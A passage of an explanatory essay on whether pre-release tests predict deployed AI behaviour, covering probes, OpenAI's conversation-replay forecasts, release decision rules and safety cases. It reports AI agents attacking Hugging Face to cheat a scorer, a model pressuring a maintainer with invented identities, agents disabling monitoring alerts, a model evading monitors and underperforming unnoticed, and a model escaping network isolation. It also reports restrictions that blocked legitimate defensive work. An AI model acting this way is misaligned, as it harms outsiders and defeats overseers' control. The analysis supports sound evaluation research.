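However, the classifier could sometimes still detect the cue after the bad behaviour had stopped, and in some runs the behaviour returned as the training pressure increased. Santos-Grueiro concludes that the method makes test-conditional behaviour harder to sustain but doesn't guarantee its removal. Training a model until a classifier can't detect awareness could also move the information somewhere the classifier doesn't cover.

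A clean result obtained by suppressing the model's awareness of being tested counts only if the same method brings out hidden behaviour in positive controls that other people built with cues unknown to the testers. Equally strong but random changes to the model's internal activity should not have the same effect, or the result might only reflect damage. Developers who suppress awareness just for the tests are testing an altered model, so they also need to show that the alteration doesn't make the model more cautious or less capable, since either could produce a clean result.

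### Looking inside instead

A probe is a small program that classifies a model's internal activity. In 2024, Anthropic researchers found that simple probes could predict with high accuracy when the company's sleeper agents were about to misbehave, without needing examples of the trigger. The researchers warned that faults planted by training might be easier to detect than those that arise naturally.

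Srivastava calculates how many samples a probe would need to estimate the risk in use. Suppose a probe correctly identifies 90% of triggers and 90% of other inputs. By Srivastava's formula, about 1.5 million samples from actual use, and as many from tests, are enough to estimate the average harm to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. Before release, a new system has no samples from actual use. A developer could use conversations with an earlier system, but would have to assume that people will use the new one in the same way. The calculation also assumes that the developer knows how accurate the probe is.

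A probe can change the probabilities even though, as Arvan would point out, its readings are just more observations that infinitely many bad functions also fit. A test-conditional model and a sound one may have different internal activity even when their answers are identical, so the likelihood ratio between them no longer has to be 1.

In the example at the start of this section, 10,000 clean tests or a million would have left the probability of test-conditional behaviour at about 2.8%. Suppose a probe flags 90% of test-conditional models and 5% of all others. If it does not flag the model, the probability falls to 0.3%. A developer can claim this improvement only if the 90% was measured on test-conditional models similar to the one it fears, and so far researchers have had to build nearly all such models themselves.

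## How well have tests predicted behaviour after release?

A developer can measure how well tests predict behaviour by writing down a forecast, releasing the system and counting the failures. OpenAI has done something close to this with recent versions of ChatGPT. Its forecasts for common faults were typically wrong by a factor of about 1.5, but one was too low by a factor of 21. In some of the best-known failures, the developer had no forecast because it had not run the relevant test.

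### When the users or the system change

Distribution shift, a difference between the test conversations and those in actual use, can make a forecast badly wrong even if the system stays the same. Suppose an assistant gives dangerous advice in one in 1,000 conversations about medication and one in a million other conversations. If 1% of the test conversations concern medication, it fails in about 1.1 in 100,000 tests. A pharmacy chain then adopts the assistant, and half of its customers' conversations concern medication. The failure rate there is about 50 in 100,000, roughly 45 times the rate in the tests.

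A developer with separate results for medication could correct the forecast by giving those results more weight, as in importance sampling. But if an assistant has just gained the ability to send emails, no earlier test shows how it uses that ability, so the developer has no relevant results to reweight.

Failure rates change from one model version to the next. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report failure rates for four successive models in ordinary ChatGPT use. The rate of hateful content per 100,000 responses was about 11 with GPT-5, 38 with GPT-5.1, 18 with GPT-5.2 and 39 with GPT-5.4. Predicting each model's rate from the previous model's would have been wrong by a factor of two or three every time. Across nine types of prohibited content, the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of 27 comparisons between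 successive models.

The new models did not cause all of this variation. For a typical fault, the rate varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next. Users may have changed what they asked for, and OpenAI adjusted the standing instructions it gave the models. Test results can therefore go out of date even if no new model is released.

### Replaying old conversations

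Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tried to reduce distribution shift by testing new models on real conversations. They picked past ChatGPT conversations at random, cut each off after a message from the user, and had the new model write the next response. An AI grader then checked the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to false claims of having finished a task. The share of responses with each kind of misbehaviour was their forecast of its rate after release. Once the model was released, they ran the same grader on its real conversations and compared the two rates.

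OpenAI published the study in June 2026. It used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. It included only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business customers and any conversation with an attached file.

The researchers did not make all the main forecasts before release, despite the study's title. They registered a first set for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They made the forecasts for earlier models retrospectively.

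### Predicting the direction of change

The simplest forecast is whether a fault will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation with difficult prompts taken from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says the company uses these prompts in its launch decisions. In the 13 cases where a fault's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right 12 times and the difficult prompts seven times.

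Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were on extremist content. All four models had a failure rate of 0.0% on the prompts in that category, so a developer relying on the test would have expected no change. In use, the rate rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 responses with GPT-5.1, fell to 0.8 with GPT-5.2 and rose to 4.6 with GPT-5.4. These rates are low, and the exact size of the first increase is uncertain.

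The score of 12 out of 13 somewhat overstates predictive accuracy, because nobody knows before release which rates will change a lot. Across all 27 comparisons, the simulation was right 20 times and the difficult prompts 16 times. A developer deciding whether to release a model knows only the size of the change the simulation forecasts. According to the published rates, the simulation forecast at least a 1.5-fold change in 12 of the 27 comparisons and got the direction right in 10 of those.

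### Predicting the rate

Forecast and actual rates were also close overall. Across 60 combinations of fault and model, their correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.91, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. OpenAI reported a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or about 7.

The correlation is less impressive than it looks because some faults are always much more common than others. A forecaster who knew only that ChatGPT invents facts far more often than it praises extremists would get a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes GPT-5.4 would have the same rates as GPT-5.2.

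Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that their forecasts would beat this simple assumption, but the results did not support it. The simulation beat the assumption for 11 of the 20 faults but did slightly worse on average (p = 0.66). It did better for eight of the 11 faults whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for only three of the nine whose rates changed less. The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 responses.

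| Fault | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The average depends heavily on a few faults. Leaving out invented facts would put the simulation ahead, and leaving out lies about tools would put it much further behind. Twenty faults in one model are too few to settle which method is better.

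The forecasts registered in March, before the release, did not clearly beat either the old rates (p = 0.64) or the difficult prompts (p = 0.13). The April forecasts seemed to beat both, partly because of errors in the comparison figures. After the researchers corrected the errors, the advantage over the difficult prompts was much weaker (p = 0.047). They say this result should not count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

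### The fault that was 21 times too common

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator and acts as though it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2. At ten million responses a day, a developer would have expected 170 cases a day and seen about 3,500. A forecast that the old rate would continue would also have been wrong, but only by a factor of three.

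To find the cause, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. The model and the users were the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulation. Flaws in the simulation explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main problem was a difference in how they ran the model, which they say they have since fixed.

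This is encouraging, because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than predict what users will do. But all four models were versions of the same product, released within about seven months. The researchers warn against expecting similar accuracy when a model gains substantially new abilities or tools.

### Could the model tell?

Replaying conversations largely avoids the problem of models recognising tests. The researchers had separate copies of GPT-5.2 classify each conversation as a test or real use. The copies classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of the real ones and 99% to 100% of the standard tests. Rare situations also appear about as often in replays as in real use, so a model can't use their frequency to detect a test.

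GPT-5.2 mentioned being tested in the written reasoning of 0.018% of real responses but only 0.007% of replayed ones. A comment under the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests this is because models become suspicious when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly, and the simulation reproduced fewer of these events.

Surprises of this kind matter more for agents, which may use hundreds of tools in one task. Testing an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. The researchers instead had a second model imitate the tools' responses for about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A third model tried to tell the simulated sessions from the real ones. At first it mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the second model the original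 session, the code and records of past tool use, this rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce.

### What replay cannot forecast

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a failure occurring once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a replay of one million. The chance of seeing it even once is about 9.5%. An assistant that serves ten million conversations a day would fail this way about once a day. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. The researchers suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily to measure lower rates.

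The researchers also looked for faults that nobody had thought to list. An audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour, and they concluded that any new kind occurred in at most about 3 in 100,000 responses. For 700,000 clean trials, the rule of three would give a limit about seven times lower. The researchers chose a more cautious limit by assuming that the audit might miss a fault until it had occurred ten times, and by allowing for up to ten new faults. There is little evidence that the audit would detect a fault even after ten occurrences. In retrospect, it would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, but that is only one fault, and a fairly common one.

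The comparison also can't show whether the grader is weak, because the forecasts and the outcomes both relied on it. If the grader missed half of all hateful responses both before and after release, the forecast would look just as accurate, but both measured rates would be half the true ones. The study covers determined attackers only if they were among ChatGPT's ordinary users.

OpenAI studied its own models with private data, so outsiders can't repeat the work. The study is more credible because its researchers registered their hypotheses and published results that went against them. They also tried the method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, as a partial substitute for the private data. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the forecasts identified which of two models would do better 64% of the time. An outside auditor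 could therefore get a rough forecast, at least for OpenAI's chat models.

### An update that users liked

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a leading model in ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

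OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update did well on most of the standard tests and that the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some of the company's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the favourable user results, and later called this the wrong decision.

The trial measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. A flattering update was probably at least as likely as a sound one to get good ratings, so those ratings were no evidence that the update was sound. Distribution shift doesn't explain the failure well, because the trial tested the actual update on actual customers.

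The update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery. It concluded that it should not treat any launch as small.

OpenAI could have tested GPT-4o for flattery before release. It had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of its release tests measured flattery. Replaying old conversations would have helped only if a grader or auditor had looked for it. The omission was more serious because, according to OpenAI, people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than they had a year earlier. OpenAI says it had not made this use a priority in its safety work.

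### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were trying to solve hacking exercises, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-in mainly to a research model for internal use only. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part.

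This failure happened during testing, when the test environment didn't contain the agents as expected, so it doesn't show that a released product behaved differently than predicted. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from each other. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could cheat it.

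Earlier evidence had contradicted the assumption of isolation. In a technical report that August, OpenAI describes agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet during training in May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents in the same kind of exercise, and the staff on call advised that the run could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI made some repairs and resumed testing on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face began four days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

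OpenAI had also unintentionally given the agents exercises that may have been impossible. The 898 exercises included 198 that no model had ever solved. These made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed with each other, so an unsolved exercise was nearly 50 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Beam, too, crossed the boundary in Gray Swan's exercises only when it had no other way to solve them. A test in which every task has a legitimate solution may reveal very little about what an agent does when it gets stuck.

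The exercises measured what the agents could do. OpenAI did not build a test of how readily they would attack systems outside the exercise until after the incident. In preliminary experiments with that test, the instructions and software that customers use reduced this behaviour by a factor of more than 100. A test under customer conditions would therefore have badly underestimated the behaviour in OpenAI's own laboratory. METR found that the agents achieved things together that none could have done alone, so testing them one at a time would also have been misleading.

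OpenAI says that its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. METR did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. Its investigators spent six days at the company and relied on AI tools to read much of the evidence. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove confidential details. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models.

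### A test on the live internet

Less than two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, AI agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations during a hacking exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute. This happened in 10 of the exercise's 122 runs, which used several models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions the institute counted, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with its safeguards against hacking switched off, took the other two.

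In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer. Scientific American reports that the maintainer rejected the code and that the institute found no evidence of harm to anyone. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not break out of their test environment. It had in effect assumed that they would use this access only to work on a simulated target.

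The institute's runs took place from 25 to 28 July, according to the technical paper quoted by Willison. OpenAI had already made the Hugging Face incident public on 21 July. In that incident, agents attacked outsiders to get through an exercise, and one of the same models was involved. The institute could have begun with a simulated internet and simulated people, or required a person to approve any contact with outsiders. Either precaution would have made the test safer, though the models might have recognised a simulation more easily.

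According to the technical paper, it is unclear how far the model understood that it was dealing with real people. Anthropic later reviewed the case and found that Mythos 5 was very difficult to divert from the attack, even when told that the developers were real (Associated Press, *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety*, 2026). A mistaken belief that everything was simulated therefore probably doesn't explain all of its behaviour, although the model may not have believed what it was told.

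Models misbehaved in ten of the 122 runs, or about 8%, but that rate combines seven models. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions came from a single run, so the other nine runs were Mythos 5's. If the institute divided the runs evenly among the models, Mythos 5 misbehaved in about half of its runs. That figure would apply only to one kind of exercise with safeguards removed.

### Why public failures don't give a failure rate

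In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed more cases, including one in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The model's task was to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. The site marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police. Anthropic had earlier tested whether the same model would commit murder or blackmail, but even if the model had not recognised those tests, they would have revealed little about how it fills in forms on strangers' websites.

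OpenAI reported that its agents had weakened an internal monitoring system and turned off some of its alerts during two coding tasks. The company said it doesn't "yet have a satisfying explanation" (Ghaffary, 2026, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*). It was still assessing whether its models had a wider tendency to avoid monitoring, so these two tasks don't yet support a forecast about other tasks.

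Such cases are not enough to calculate how often tested systems fail. The public hears about failures that someone noticed, investigated and chose to disclose, and rarely hears about systems that behaved as expected. Suppose 20 tested systems have failed publicly. The known failure rate is 2% if developers released 1,000 such systems and 20% if they released 100. Either rate would be too low if some failures never became public.

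The number of known cases also depends on how hard companies look. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six incidents at once while introducing a new internal process for reporting them (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). A company that searches its records carefully can appear less safe than one that doesn't. The most recent months will also usually look better than they were, because disclosure can take time. Haiku's false tip dates from 18 July, but Anthropic disclosed it on 9 October.

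A single public failure can refute a universal claim, such as "agents in this environment can't reach the internet", and show developers which assumption to test next. But to estimate a rate, researchers would need a list of systems and forecasts drawn up before release, a fixed definition of failure, and equally thorough monitoring of every system on the list. Williams and colleagues did this on a small scale by choosing their 20 faults in advance and reporting all of them, including those whose rates barely changed.

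## When is the evidence enough to deploy?

A developer has to decide whether to release a system before anyone knows its failure rate in use. The decision depends on how likely the system is to be unsafe, and on how much harm would come from releasing an unsafe system compared with delaying a safe one. Passing the same tests may be enough evidence to release an assistant that writes jokes, but far too little to release one that advises on drug doses.

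### Accepting without believing

In *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen distinguished believing a claim from accepting it. Believing a claim means being disposed to feel that it is true, which people can't do at will. They can, however, choose to accept a claim, which means adopting a policy of using it as a premise in a certain context. During a trial, a defence lawyer may accept that a client is innocent while privately doubting it. Likewise, a developer planning a pilot with 1,000 users may accept that an assistant fails in fewer than one conversation in a million, but not accept this when planning a release to 100 million.

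Bas van Fraassen distinguished acceptance from belief differently in *The Scientific Image* (1980). He held that accepting a scientific theory means believing that it is right about everything observable, without having to believe in unobservable things such as electrons. A behavioural model is only about observable behaviour, including behaviour nobody has seen yet, so accepting it in his sense would mean believing all of it. His distinction therefore doesn't help a developer who wants to accept the model without believing it, and provisional acceptance of a tested system has to be acceptance in Cohen's sense.

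Acceptance of that kind is voluntary, so a developer could accept a claim just because it was convenient. There has to be a standard for when acceptance is reasonable.

### Who decides how much is enough?

Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that how strong the evidence for a hypothesis should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. No amount of evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has judged that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner compared the claim that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the claim that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. Most people would demand much more confidence in the first claim.

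Richard Jeffrey argued in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and let the people who act on it weigh the consequences. One hypothesis can matter to many decisions with different stakes, so no single level of evidence would suit them all. A games company and a hospital, for example, may rely on the same tests of the same AI system.

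Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability still accepts the hypothesis that the probability has that value. Jeffrey held that having a degree of confidence doesn't involve accepting any claim about it.

Jeffrey's division of labour works well in AI testing, but testers can't follow it completely. They usually know more about the attacks than about who will use the system, so they should report the number of tests, the number of failures and how often their procedure finds known faults. The people responsible for the release can then weigh the consequences. But testers also have to decide whether a partly helpful answer to a dangerous request counts as a failure. A tester who chooses a lenient judge lowers the measured failure rate, and so makes part of the release decision.

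Kaur's remedy is a reporting form. Before testing, evaluators would specify the smallest difference they want to be able to detect. They would also publish the loss ratio and the prior odds that determine how much evidence they require, so that a reader who disagrees with either can redo the calculation.

### A rule for release

The loss ratio, *L*, is the cost of releasing an unsafe system divided by the cost of needlessly delaying an acceptable one. The expected cost of releasing is the probability that the system is unsafe times the cost of a wrong release. The expected cost of waiting is the probability that it is acceptable times the cost of a needless delay. Releasing is therefore no worse than waiting when

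P(unsafe) / P(acceptable) ≤ 1/L

In Kaur's example, a regulator considers a wrong release 100 times as bad as a needless delay, so the odds that the system is unsafe must be no more than 1 to 100, a probability of about 1%. Starting from even odds, the regulator needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100. If an unsafe system fails once in 100 trials and an acceptable system fails half as often, that takes 915 trials without a failure. If the unsafe system fails once in 10,000 trials, and the acceptable system again half as often, it takes 92,097. Kaur thinks current practice can comfortably manage 915 trials but not 92,097.

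The table extends this calculation to other loss ratios and priors.

| Loss ratio | Probability of "unsafe" before testing | Clean trials if an unsafe system fails 1 in 100 times | If it fails 1 in 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 458 | 46,049 |
| 100 | 10% | 478 | 48,156 |
| 100 | 50% | 915 | 92,097 |
| 100 | 90% | 1,351 | 136,038 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 1,829 | 184,193 |

Raising the loss ratio from 100 to 10,000 only doubles the number of clean trials needed, because each one multiplies the odds by the same factor. Testing for a failure that is 100 times rarer takes about 100 times as many trials. If the statistical assumptions are right, testers therefore need only a rough estimate of the loss ratio, but a good idea of which failure rate would be unacceptable.

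The assumptions matter more as the loss ratio rises. In the earlier example of an assistant with a 2% prior probability of misbehaving only outside tests, the odds that it was unsafe were still about 1 to 31 after a clean result. Even perfect tests of the same kind would only have brought them to 1 to 35. A regulator with a loss ratio of 30 could approve the release, but one with a loss ratio of 100 could not, however many tests of that kind the assistant passed. A high loss ratio can therefore require a different kind of evidence, such as the probe in that example. If the probe also cleared the assistant, the odds would fall to about 1 to 143, which is low enough for the stricter regulator to approve the release.

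### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes that the developer chooses only once between releasing a system and delaying it. But a developer who waits can still release later and may learn something in the meantime, while published weights can't be taken back. Suppose the loss ratio is 100 and the odds are 1 to 125, so the rule permits release. The expected harm of releasing is then about 0.8 times the harm of a needless delay. If another week of testing does a tenth as much harm as that delay and would catch 90% of faults, testing first reduces the total expected harm to about 0.2 times the harm of the delay, so it is the better choice even though the rule permits immediate release.

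People also disagree about how much harm an unsafe system would do. Someone who thinks the worst outcome is an embarrassing news story might put the loss ratio at 10, while someone who fears a large cyber attack might put it at 10,000. If both agree that the system has a 1% chance of being unsafe, the first would release it and the second would not. More accurate testing wouldn't settle the disagreement unless it changed that probability substantially.

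The people who choose the loss ratio may not be the ones who pay for a mistake. Suppose a wrong release would do $1 billion of damage, and the developer would have to pay $50 million of that. A needless delay would cost the developer $10 million and its customers another $10 million. The loss ratio is 50 for society as a whole but only 5 for the developer. A developer that considered only its own costs would release a system with a 16% chance of being unsafe, although the limit should be about 2% when everyone's costs are counted.

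A developer's caution can also harm outsiders. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted its restrictions on GPT-6 Astra would stop some agencies and businesses from doing legitimate work on their own defences. If an attacker exploits a weakness that the system would have helped one of these organisations find, the organisation is harmed partly because the developer was cautious.

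### Combining tests with other evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power have used safety cases for a long time. The argument divides an overall claim into smaller ones, each with its own evidence. It can therefore combine a clean test result with evidence that testing can't provide, such as a record of how the developer trained the system or the performance of a monitor that watches it in use.

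Apollo Research has a task at OpenAI that shows how such an argument might look. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
- Strong evaluations and red teaming do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

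Only the second claim depends mainly on adversarial tests. If that claim were false because a model recognised the tests, the other three could still provide some protection.

How much protection a monitor adds to adversarial testing depends on whether both can fail on the same system. Suppose a system has a 2% chance of attempting sabotage in use, and a monitor would miss 10% of such systems. If the two failures are independent, the chance of undetected sabotage is 0.2%. But a system that can hide its intentions from testers may also be able to hide them from the monitor. If every system that would attempt sabotage could do this, the monitor would add no protection and the chance would remain 2%.

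Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that regulators should require developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify them to outside experts. They list three assumptions about existing systems: that the evaluators have considered every relevant way the system could cause harm, that the test tasks are good substitutes for the dangerous ones, and that elicitation was adequate. The second is demanding because a system that fails a test task might still be able to do the dangerous task by a different route. Failing the test is evidence of safety only if any system that can do the dangerous task can also do the test task.

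Barnett and Thiergart list seven more assumptions about forecasts for future systems. One is that warning signs will appear long enough before the dangerous ability for developers to stop in time. They think nobody can currently justify this assumption, because nobody can predict whether there will be a gap or how long it will be.

They are more optimistic about testing for misuse by people than for harm a system might cause on its own initiative, where they know of no way to show that evaluators have brought out everything the system can do. For misuse, evaluators can have an advantage over attackers if they test a version without safeguards and are allowed to train it further, while the public gets only monitored access.

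They propose that development should stop if the evaluations reveal unacceptable danger or if the developer can't justify the assumptions. Applied strictly, the second condition would halt work on any system that might be able to cause severe harm by itself, however well it did in tests. The proposal ignores losses from delay, which makes sense only if the loss ratio is very high. A regulator with a lower ratio could still require developers to declare their assumptions. For example, a reviewer who asked OpenAI to justify its assumption that the agents in its July exercises were isolated might have found the evidence from May that contradicted it.

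### Starting small

A developer can also release a system to a few users and expand access if nothing goes wrong. Bengio and colleagues recommend a cautious, graduated rollout, as in clinical trials, for studying how AI systems affect users' mental health. In *Bootstrapping Confidence in Future Safety Based on Past Safe Operation* (2021), a paper on driverless cars, Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and Lorenzo Strigini worked out when safe operation on a small scale supports the confidence needed for a larger one. They call this reasoning bootstrapping.

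A simple version uses the conservative Bayesian method from the section on failure rates. Suppose an assessor can justify 90% confidence that an assistant never fails in a certain way, and knows nothing about its failure rate *x* in the remaining 10% of cases. After *k* clean conversations, the probability of at least one failure in the next *m* is

0.1 × [(1 − x)ᵏ − (1 − x)ᵏ⁺ᵐ] / [0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − x)ᵏ]

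The assessor then assumes the value of *x* that makes this probability highest. A very high failure rate would already have produced a failure, and a very low one probably wouldn't produce one in the next stage, so the worst value is in between. After 10,000 clean conversations, with 10,000 more to come, that value is about one in 14,000.

| Size of the next stage | Highest chance of at least one failure |
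|---|---|
| A tenth of all conversations so far | 0.4% |
| As many as so far | 2.6% |
| Ten times as many | 7.3% |
| 1,000 times as many | 9.9% |

A developer that went straight from 10,000 clean trials to ten million conversations would get almost no benefit from the trials, because the risk of a failure could still be almost 10%, which is what the assessor had estimated before they began. If the developer doubled the total number of conversations at each stage, it would pass ten million after ten stages, and the risk of a failure at each stage would be at most 2.6%. The chance of a failure at some point would still be up to 10%, but the developer would probably discover it earlier. An assistant that failed once in 100,000 conversations would fail about 100 times on its first day if it served ten million people at once. With staged release, the first failure would typically come after about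 100,000 conversations, and the developer could then stop the release.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solve the problem for assessors with more detailed beliefs and for records that include failures. They stress that a prior is pessimistic only relative to a particular claim, so an assessor who wants to prove a different claim has to find the worst-case prior for that claim.

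The argument requires the system and its use to stay the same. If the developer retrains the assistant between stages, the earlier conversations may no longer count as evidence. Each stage may also bring in different people. Trusted security researchers are unlikely to use an assistant as a criminal would, so their clean record is weak evidence for a public release. Some failures, such as a flaw in computer code, might take months to appear, so a developer may have to wait after a stage ends before counting it as clean and starting the next one.

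### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for releasing its most capable systems, doesn't set a maximum acceptable probability of harm, so an outsider can't tell from it how much risk OpenAI's leadership would tolerate. The company may not deploy a system with High capability in a dangerous area until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. For Critical capability, the next level up, this condition also applies during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

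GPT-6 Astra was the first system that OpenAI rated Critical in cyber security. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In expert-led assessments, Astra broke out of a hardened browser's protections and gained full control of a hardened operating system. This part of the evidence is strong, because a few successes like these are enough to establish a capability.

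Showing that the safeguards work is harder. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra did not refuse the remaining 8.5%, so OpenAI relies on classifiers and monitoring to stop them.

OpenAI also built a test from the exercises in the Hugging Face incident. It gave models the hardest tasks and checked whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted such attacks in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI's announcement does not include the number of tests, so readers can't calculate an upper limit on Astra's rate. But Sol is a positive control. If Astra attempted attacks at the same rate, it would have only a 1.6% chance of passing even five independent tests. Readers can therefore reasonably conclude that Astra behaves better than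 Sol in this environment, though Astra may have been better at recognising the trap.

A government test gave a much less favourable result. On 28 September, 25 days after the release began, the UK AI Security Institute published results for a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is compatible with the result of OpenAI's own test, because the environments differed and a more capable system is more likely to complete an attack it starts. But it rules out a general claim that Astra stays within its task when the classifiers are off, so the case for releasing Astra depends more on those classifiers than OpenAI's test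 suggests.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. It also reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to write anything incriminating there. When researchers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on evaluations without being detected and sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. These results make the drop in flags harder to interpret. If the monitor relied on written reasoning and caught only half as large a share of Astra's misbehaviour as of Sol's, the flags would have halved even if Astra behaved no better.

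OpenAI began the release on 3 September but initially limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. In the release rule, this reduces the harm a mistake would cause, but not the probability that the system is unsafe. It is a sensible response to uncertain evidence, as long as OpenAI doesn't treat good behaviour by selected testers as proof that anyone could safely have the same access.

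OpenAI has since repeated the approach. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that on 5 November the company gave a new specialised model to some of the customers in its programme for authorised security work, and planned to give it to the rest within weeks. On the same day it gave every customer in the programme access to an older model, GPT-5.6 Cyber. Delaying the new model would have had a real downside, because OpenAI says its researchers had used it to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla rated as high severity. But a few weeks of use by vetted professionals can't reveal much about rare failures.

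### Holding a system back

OpenAI decided against its planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) attributes the decision to tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. A few observed failures can justify holding a system back, even though thousands of clean tests may not justify releasing it. OpenAI ran the tests and applied its own standard, but the decision is more credible than a release on similar evidence would have been, because it went against the company's commercial interest.

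Training can be dangerous even if the developer never releases the system. On 20 September, a model in training got around its network isolation and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability adds complexity that makes aviation's rigour hard to match.

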